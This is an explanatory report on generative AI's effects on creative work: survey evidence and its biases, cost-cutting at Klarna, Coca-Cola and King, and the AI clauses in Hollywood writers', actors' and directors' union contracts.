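One of Hasan's programmers gives a reason to doubt that correcting AI output always pays badly. He said that clients build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. Correcting software may pay better than correcting writing or translation because clients notice the errors more easily. A client whose program crashes knows that he needs an expert, but a client who can't read Portuguese won't notice a bad sentence in his Portuguese brochure. He may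 therefore think that anyone could do the corrections.

The loss of skill probably also differs between trades. An illustrator who redraws a generated fox still draws for six hours, so she keeps practising drawing but gets less practice at composition. A writer who corrects generated text may hardly write at all.

Artists are also taking on the unpaid task of proving that they did the work. One participant told Jiang and colleagues that she now records her process for most of her pieces because she fears being falsely accused of using AI.

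### Creators who gained

Photographers outside the association are much less negative about AI. Digital Camera World's *Only 12.3 percent of respondents didn't use AI* describes a 2025 survey of the trade in which 31.8 percent called AI outright positive, 11.6 percent called it outright negative, and the rest were in between. The association's members work for advertising campaigns, books and magazines, where clients can often use generated pictures instead, which isn't an option for couples who want photographs of their own wedding.

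The benefit people mention most is relief from tedious work. One of Hasan's interviewees, who runs a digital marketing agency, used two AI systems every day and said the work took much less time. Even among the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey, 92 percent of whom strongly disliked generative AI, a few used chatbots to choose marketing keywords or transcribe meetings. Gallup describes artists who use AI mainly in the early stages of a piece, to try out ideas quickly. It suggests that AI could also help them write to venues, produce publicity and book travel, which is the division of labour Maciejewska wanted.

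AI can also make a project affordable. Suppose the illustrator wants a short animated trailer for her comic, and an animator would charge £2,000. If she could never have paid that, making a rough trailer with AI gives her something new and no animator loses a job. If she had saved the money and was about to hire somebody, an animator would lose the job. She and the animator could then both answer a survey truthfully, with her reporting a new project and the animator reporting a lost commission.

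Those who gain this way may already have been doing well. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports on a survey in which over half of creative workers used AI, and use was higher among those who could "afford to take the risk", so it is hard to credit AI with their success. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* describes data in which frequent users of AI were more satisfied with their jobs but also more burnt out. Both links became much weaker once researchers allowed for lasting differences between people, so who takes up AI probably explains a good part of them.

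Others gained by refusing AI. A printmaker and illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of generated art "just brought me more customers", and another artist had clients who chose her partly because she doesn't use AI. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, based on conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025, reports that some illustrators and their agencies had thrived as work with visible brushstrokes began to sell for more. This fits the experiment in which buyers paid less for exclusivity when a machine had made the work.

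The market for handmade illustration is probably small. A café that wants a cheap menu won't pay extra for a hand-painted one, and an illustrator who used to make a living from menus would have to find a new kind of client. Only 17 percent of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey felt positive about the future of their careers. In a British survey of creative workers, Queen Mary University of London found that freelancers faced the highest risks and that only a few employees reported improvements.

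### Who answers, and what they can know

People with something to complain about are more likely to fill in a survey about AI. The photographers' survey is one of the few with a known response rate, so it is possible to work out how much this could matter. If a fifth of members replied and 58 percent of them had lost work, the share among all members could be anywhere between two extremes:

- No one who stayed silent had lost work: 0.2 × 58% ≈ 12 percent
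- Everyone who stayed silent had lost work: 12% + 80% = 92 percent

The true share is probably below 58 percent, though neither extreme is likely. The illustrators' association shared its survey openly, so nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't respond. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that describing their study as one of workplace impacts may have attracted artists with strong negative views.

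The trade bodies also ran their surveys to win an argument. In the invitation to its 2025 survey, *AI and Copyright Consultation Survey for Illustrators*, the Association of Illustrators said that the creative industries "strongly oppose" a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. The 2026 invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opened with a list of harms that some illustrators were already seeing, including reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in briefs. Respondents then reported those same harms. Most had surely experienced them, but a reminder just beforehand makes people more likely to count a doubtful case.

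The organisations' campaigning is most visible in how they present their results. In its press release *Brave New World?* (2026), the Association of Photographers said that members' income was "down by 142%". Income cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The 142 percent was the rise in the average reported loss, and income had gone up.

On the other hand, the illustrators' association did ask people whom AI had not affected to reply, and it published the warning about the wider economy. The Japanese league wants AI companies to share their profits with creators, yet it reported a modest 12 percent. Researchers who are not campaigning on the issue have also measured falls in postings for freelance writing and image work. The trade bodies are therefore very likely right that their members are losing work, even if their figures for how much are unreliable.

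Even an honest respondent may not know why work stopped coming. A café owner who generates this year's menu with AI may simply not contact the illustrator he used to hire. Suppose an illustrator's commissions fall from thirty to eighteen. Three clients told her they were using AI, four closed or cut their budgets, and five said nothing. She could reasonably report three losses to AI, or eight if she counts the silent clients, and if she is angry enough she might report all twelve.

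She could also miss some losses caused by AI. Suppose another illustrator loses his café clients to AI, starts bidding for school brochures, and wins one that would have been hers. She would correctly say that she lost the job to a rival, but he was bidding only because of AI.

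## Company decisions and union contracts

Freelancers seldom learn why a client stopped hiring them, but a few large companies have said publicly which creative tasks they gave to AI and how much time or money it saved. Klarna did so for marketing images and copy, and Coca-Cola for its Christmas advertisements. At King, a games developer, most of what is known comes from unnamed staff. Hollywood studios also have to decide which creative work to give to AI, but since 2023 their union contracts have made it more expensive to replace writers and actors.

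### Klarna's marketing budget

In May 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing, according to Reuters' *Klarna using GenAI to cut marketing costs by $10 million annually* (2024). According to the announcement, carried in Finextra's *AI helps Klarna cut marketing agency spend by 25%*, $6 million of this was saved on producing images and $4 million on outside suppliers, such as translators, production companies and social media agencies. Klarna had made more than 1,000 images in three months with Midjourney, DALL-E and similar software. Developing an idea into a finished image took seven days instead of six weeks, including quality and legal checks. An in-house tool called Copy Assistant let Klarna use AI for 80 percent of its copywriting.

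The announcement credits AI with 37 percent of the savings in marketing, so the whole cut was much larger:

$10 million / 0.37 ≈ $27 million a year

By Klarna's own account, about $17 million of the savings came from sources other than AI. Wayt later reported in *Klarna's AI Savings* that sales and marketing costs fell 16 percent, or about $31 million, to $161 million in the first nine months of 2024. If AI saved $10 million a year, it would account for $7.5 million of that nine-month drop, or about a quarter. Klarna was cutting its marketing budget anyway, and AI was one way it did so.

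David Sandström, Klarna's chief marketing officer, explained the reasoning in Digiday's *How Klarna is using AI for cost savings*. He divides marketing money into "working" and "nonworking". Money spent on advertising space is working, because it reaches customers. Fees for agencies, production, strategy and translation are nonworking, and Klarna wants that share to be as small as possible. An illustrator's fee is therefore nonworking, regardless of the quality of the picture. Sandström also said that the price of distribution had not changed. AI reduced what Klarna paid for pictures but not for television slots, and the company put some of the savings into advertising space.

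He also complained that a company might spend three weeks and $100,000 on test shoots and storyboards before finding out that it disliked the idea, whereas AI could sketch it within an hour. He described storyboards as drawings "made to be thrown away". But a storyboard artist is paid for the discarded drawings too, and may enjoy making them. Maciejewska wanted AI to take the tasks that workers hate, but at Klarna the person paying for the work decided which tasks were a nuisance.

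In September 2024 Sandström said of his marketing team of about 100 people, "We're not replacing anyone", according to Tech.eu's *I don't think we are going to see AI-produced Super Bowl ads* (2024). He had told Digiday that the marketing staff had shrunk because Klarna sometimes hired in other areas instead of replacing people who left. Both statements can be true if nobody lost their job because of AI. Neither covers outside suppliers such as agencies and translators, who aren't counted in Klarna's headcount. Klarna cut its spending on these suppliers by a quarter.

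Klarna used no generative AI in its big campaign that autumn, with the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Sandström said the company kept the software for smaller campaigns and "mundane work". This fits the cost rule, since a worse result loses more value in a global campaign than in a picture for the app's Mother's Day page.

Staff had less choice about using AI. In Deloitte Digital's *The secret to Klarna's AI advantage* (2025), Sandström said that Klarna measured AI use and had been "almost forcing people to use it in the beginning". Managers sometimes set tasks that were impossible without it, such as translating a text into 15 languages by Monday. He also doubted that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, would publicly celebrate anything that didn't involve AI. Sandström sometimes makes a first version of an idea himself in Google's video generator and passes it to professionals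 to finish. Designers who receive their boss's generated clip are in much the same position as the illustrators whose clients send them a finished picture of a fox under an oak.

In the same interview he said that AI was not yet "fully production ready", and that Klarna was using it only to do the same things faster and at lower cost. The budget cuts continued. Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that in 2026 he set up an AI imitation of himself that annoyed staff could phone, because "I just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore". Klarna's better-known retreat from AI was in customer service, where it returned to a mix of chatbots and human agents, as Miller (2026) describes in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*.

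### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released three 60-second remakes, made with generative AI, of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 advertisement showing lit-up trucks driving through snow. A different production studio made each one, and all had the same smooth look, according to Marketing Brew's *Inside the making of one of Coca-Cola's controversial holiday commercials* (2024). Critics complained, especially about the human faces. In 2025 Coca-Cola made new versions with two of the studios, Silverside AI and Secret Level, and filled them with animals instead.

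Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, called the technology "a powerful force multiplier for creativity" (Mondal, *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola's Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash*). The company's chief marketing officer, Manolo Arroyo, said that production was cheaper and took about a month instead of a year (The Decoder, *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI*). Silverside said it took two months instead of a year (Tom's Guide, *Coca-Cola turns to AI for its Christmas ad in 2025*). Arroyo and Silverside may have been counting from different starting points.

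The company's film about the making of the advertisement says that five AI specialists worked through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists*. This gives an idea of how much checking the method needs:

70,000 / (5 × 30) ≈ 467 clips per person per day

Over an eight-hour day, that is nearly one clip a minute, with no weekends off. If the finished film had thirty shots, the team kept about one clip in 2,300, far fewer than the one in ten in the café owner's calculation. The method was still worth using, because a poor clip takes seconds to reject and the alternative was a year of animation or filming.

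Dataconomy reports that about 100 people, not just the five specialists, worked on Coca-Cola's advertisement, roughly as many as on the company's earlier Christmas advertisements without AI. But the same number of people can do less paid work. If 100 people each spend 25 days on a conventional production and 10 days on an AI one, the paid days fall from 2,500 to 1,000. Coca-Cola hasn't disclosed the cost, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the saving came from fees and how much from sets, cameras and travel. It is also unclear how many of the 100 did the kind of work that animators and film crews did before.

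The audience's response was hostile, at least on YouTube. Seton Hall University's student newspaper put Coca-Cola's 2025 film at about 10,000 likes and 160,000 dislikes, and the 2024 version with human faces at about 3,000 and 24,000. These are estimates, because YouTube no longer shows dislikes. They also count only people annoyed or amused enough to click, many of whom had probably come because of the controversy. The top comment called it "The most profitable commercial in Pepsi's history". None of this shows whether anyone bought less Coca-Cola, which the company is better placed to judge.

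After a year of complaints, Coca-Cola replaced the people on screen with animals in the second film but kept using AI. It also said that it planned to use AI more in future projects. Other advertisers are using AI too, with less public attention. According to Pulse's *Faster, Cheaper, AI-Made*, trade groups estimate that 30 percent of digital advertisements in 2025 used generative AI, including ads that people made and AI only enhanced.

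### The level designers at King

King, which belongs to Microsoft, makes the phone game Candy Crush Saga, which had more than 18,700 levels by May 2025. King used AI to help developers make them. Fortune (2025) reported that designers would have found it "extremely difficult" to update so many levels without a first pass by AI. GameFromScratch's *Candy Crush Developer King Announce Layoffs* reports that King's technology chief, Steve Collins, described the tools in 2023 as a way to improve the player's experience and cut out the boring parts of making games.

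Two months after the Fortune article, King was cutting about 200 jobs as part of wider layoffs at Microsoft. MobileGamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools* then published claims from several people at the company, none of whom it named. The evidence for the different parts of the story varies:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI helps to make and revise levels | King, before the layoffs |
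| King is cutting about 200 jobs | Bloomberg |
| AI tools will in effect replace many of the people who built and trained them | Unnamed staff |
| Most of level design has gone, and copywriters are losing their jobs to AI | One unnamed source |
| The team behind another game, Farm Heroes Saga, is losing about 50 people, half its number | Unnamed staff |

Several other outlets repeated MobileGamer.biz's story, including Video Games Chronicle in *Laid off King staff are reportedly being replaced by AI tools* and ScreenHub in *Candy Crush studio King is allegedly replacing staff with AI*, so the number of articles doesn't add to the evidence. The unnamed staff had good reason to be angry, but they also knew better than anyone what the tools could do. ScreenHub quotes one who found it "crazy" that King had cut most of the level design team after the designers had spent months building tools to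 make levels faster.

King's explanation that AI does the first pass and designers do the rest doesn't contradict them. As with the ten illustrators who doubled their output, King's designers can all keep their jobs only if the company wants enough extra levels, and it may not. A player who finished five levels a day would need about ten years to get through 18,700, so only the most devoted players run out.

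AI is unlikely to explain all 200 job cuts. Video Games Chronicle reports that the cuts fell mainly on middle managers, copywriters and designers of the game's menus and screens, and a level-making tool does not do a manager's job. King may also have halved the team on one older game because it expected the game to earn less. The case that AI replaced workers is strongest for copywriting and level design, the tasks that staff said the tools performed.

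King told its staff it would present a new structure in September, after negotiating with unions, which left many employees waiting all summer to learn whether they still had a job. These negotiations came after the company had announced the cuts, whereas Hollywood unions had bargained over AI before most studios had much use for it.

### What the writers' contract does to a studio's sums

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI clauses after its 2023 strike. The clauses allow studios to use AI but make it less profitable. Under the contract, AI is not a writer, and a script it produces doesn't count as existing material when the studio works out a writer's fee or credit. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company therefore can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite.

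Suppose a writer would get $150,000 for a new screenplay and $60,000 for rewriting an old one. Without the clause, a studio could generate a bad draft for a few dollars, pay the writer $60,000 to rewrite it, and save about $90,000. With the clause, the studio pays $150,000 either way, though an AI draft might still save it a few weeks. Freelance copywriters and illustrators have no such protection, so their clients can generate the first version and pay them a lower rate to correct it.

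Two other clauses affect control. A studio must tell a writer if any material it gives her came from AI. It also can't require her to use AI, although she may choose to if the company agrees. Klarna's practice of setting tasks that are impossible without AI would be hard to reconcile with the second clause.

The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps these terms and adds one (WGA, 2026). A studio that sells an AI developer the right to train on writers' scripts must notify the guild in writing and, if asked, discuss the deal, including payment to writers "if any". Writers have no guaranteed share of the money. The clause applies only when the buyer is a separate company, the studio gets paid, and the system is available to the public, so a studio that trained a private system on its own scripts would not have to tell the guild under this clause.

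Negotiators had priorities other than AI in 2026. The WGA's summary calls the health fund a key focus, because a shrinking industry had left fewer writers paying in. The clause that does most to preserve jobs doesn't mention AI. It requires many series to employ at least two writers during filming, besides the showrunner (the writer in charge), each for up to 20 weeks or more, and it will cover more series from January 2027. Even if AI makes those writers faster, the studio can't hire one instead of two.

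### Actors, replicas and invented performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had a different problem, because software can copy a particular person, which the contract calls a digital replica. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that under the 2023 terms, a producer needs the actor's consent and must give a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. Permission buried in the standard terms doesn't count. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) adds that the studio owns the replica but must ask the actor again for each new project.

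Pay depends on how many days the actor would otherwise have worked. If an actor earns $1,500 a day and her replica performs scenes that would have taken her four days, the studio owes her $6,000 but saves the cost of the set and crew. She gets four days off on full pay. The designer with the six-hour posters would have liked that outcome, and hardly any worker in the Danish survey reported it. There are exceptions to the rule. For example, an actor whose guaranteed pay already covers those days gets nothing extra.

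Under a separate rule for extras, the contract covers a set number of them on each production, and studios can't fill those places with replicas. Beyond that number, a studio may generate as large a crowd as it likes.

Members ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026, with more than 91 percent in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes to AI terms, most of which close gaps in the earlier contract:

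| What the studio wants to do | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Make a replica from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor | Unclear whether the protections applied | They apply |
| Use a replica that somebody else made | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least a day's minimum pay, plus residuals (payments when a film or show is shown again) |
| Dub an actor into another language with her replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
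| Use a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Not allowed where the actor could refuse to work |
| Give a human role to an invented AI performer | Notify the union and bargain | Also show that it adds "significant additional value" |

The last row covers synthetics, the contract's term for AI-generated characters that look like people but copy nobody in particular. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Actors had hoped for a "Tilly tax", under which a studio would pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned for the role, but studios refused. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two people at studios who said they didn't want to set terms for something still hypothetical.

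The compromise relies on delay and risk. A studio has to argue that the synthetic adds value compared with a human actor and also with a digital replica of one, and the union expects this to take about a month. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek more than the actor's fee in damages. Say that a small role costs $20,000 with a human and $5,000 with a synthetic, and that the studio thinks it has an even chance of losing a $40,000 award. The expected cost of the synthetic is then:

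$5,000 + 0.5 × $40,000 = $25,000

The human actor is now cheaper, before counting the month. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so nobody knows how likely the studio is to lose in arbitration. If arbitrators accepted almost any artistic reason, the studio's chance of losing might be one in ten, the expected cost would be $9,000, and the clause would protect few small roles. A tax equal to the actor's fee would have been simpler, because the studio could never have saved the fee by replacing the actor.

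Advertising has something closer to that tax. The union's 2025 contract for commercials requires payment of one and a half times the session fee when a replica performs, and SAG-AFTRA says this removes the economic advantage of using synthetic performers. The rule may matter for an advertisement about a family, but it does little for anyone when the characters are all animals, such as a sloth, a panda and seals.

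The directors' 2026 agreement gives them control over AI-generated footage, reaffirms that a person must do their work, and sets up employer-funded training, according to their union, the DGA (2026).

### Creative workers without such a contract

Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes these as the agreements of the "above-the-line" unions, meaning writers, actors and directors. Storyboard artists, animators, editors and visual effects artists work under other contracts or none, although much of what image and video generators produce resembles their work. For example, a studio that generates a storyboard with AI has no obligation to the WGA.

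Even actors aren't fully covered by their main contract, which mostly excludes micro-dramas (very short serials filmed for phones). Actors who work on these negotiate their own rates. Video game performers have their own ratified contract with AI terms, and its full text was available by January 2026 (Smizer and Thomas, 2026, *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*). It covers people who voice and act out characters, so it wouldn't have helped King's level designers or copywriters.

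Freelance illustrators, copywriters, translators and stock photographers have the least protection. In the United States, competition law generally prevents independent contractors from agreeing on minimum fees, while screenwriters can bargain together because studios hire them as employees. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers back, and a café owner who can get a picture for £10.50 doesn't need an illustrator the way a studio with a half-finished series needs its writers.

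A union contract also cannot create work. Its minimum fees apply only to what studios decide to make, and Hollywood lost many of its jobs because studios were making fewer films and series.

### Who decides, and what goes first

Outside suppliers were the first to lose work at Klarna and Coca-Cola. Klarna cut its spending on them by a quarter while its own team shrank only as people left, and Coca-Cola gave two AI studios a job that would otherwise have gone to conventional producers. This matches Ramp's payment records, in which freelance spending fell early and steeply. A manager who drops a supplier avoids redundancy pay and doesn't have to work alongside the people affected. King is an exception because the people who lost their jobs there were employees. But its cuts were part of a much larger round at Microsoft, and a company that is already making redundancies has accepted the expense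 and the bad feeling.

Companies adopted AI because of management orders as well as prices. Under the cost rule, a manager compares a person with a program for each task. At Klarna, staff instead treated AI as the starting point for everything, and colleagues would ask whether they had run a piece of work through ChatGPT. A person then keeps a task only if somebody argues for it. Former King staff likewise said that management had told developers to train the tools. Such orders can push AI into tasks where it saves little, which may be one reason reported savings differ from real ones.

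None of the executives mentioned asking workers which tasks they wanted to give up. Collins did want to remove the boring parts of game development, and updating thousands of old levels is surely one of them. For at least a couple of years, King looked like a good counterexample to the complaint that AI takes the enjoyable work, because the software did the repetitive first pass and designers stayed to decide whether a level was fun.

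That arrangement seems to have depended on King wanting more from its designers than they had time to do. If the staff accounts are right, the same tools made it easier to let people go once King wanted fewer of them. Tedious work is also part of what employers pay for. If a designer spends half her week adjusting old levels and AI takes over that half, she has a better job as long as the company finds other work worth paying her to do. The environment designers who tried *GenTune* in two studios also kept their work and liked the tool, but that trial lasted three days.

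Coca-Cola's advertisement is a weaker counterexample from animation. AI took over the slowest part of the process, about as many people took part as before, and artists retouched the results, but their work changed a good deal. Someone who used to animate a polar bear and now picks the most convincing of several hundred generated seals still works in animation, but probably no longer does the work she trained for.

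### Savings that companies inflate or keep quiet

Klarna's figure of $6 million in savings on images is misleading, though not dishonest. The company had saved $1.5 million in the first quarter of 2024, so the $6 million appears to be a forecast for the full year at the same rate. Sandström also told Digiday that Klarna had been spending $6 million in total on images, so saving that much would mean the new images were free. Yet he said in the same interview that Klarna paid for the software, though only a fraction of what an agency costs, and that creative directors and others still worked on the pictures. The calculation probably leaves out their salaries.

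Klarna's announcement quotes Sandström as saying that AI had removed the need for stock imagery, but when Digiday asked about the stock agency Getty, he wasn't sure that Klarna had ever had an account there. He also wasn't sure that Siemiatkowski, whose post about the savings had gone viral, knew in detail how the marketing department worked. Klarna had a financial reason to sound confident, because investors pay more for a company that can grow without hiring, and Wayt describes its publicity about AI as part of a rebranding before a possible sale of shares to the public.

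Other companies have reasons to say as little as possible. Coca-Cola reports that its advertisement was cheaper but won't give the cost. AI studios could use an exact figure to work out how much more to charge next time, and critics could compare it with the fees that animators and actors didn't get. Politano noted that media companies also worry about a backlash and about their copyrights. A firm may therefore overstate AI's role to its shareholders and understate it to its customers in the same year.

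Outsiders would learn more if companies published what they paid outside suppliers before and after adopting generative AI, how many days their own staff spent on the work, and how much they spent on software. Klarna has published part of the first figure. In Hollywood, the WGA's disclosure clause gives writers the right to know whether a script they are given was generated by AI, a right illustrators lack when a client sends them a picture and asks for something similar.
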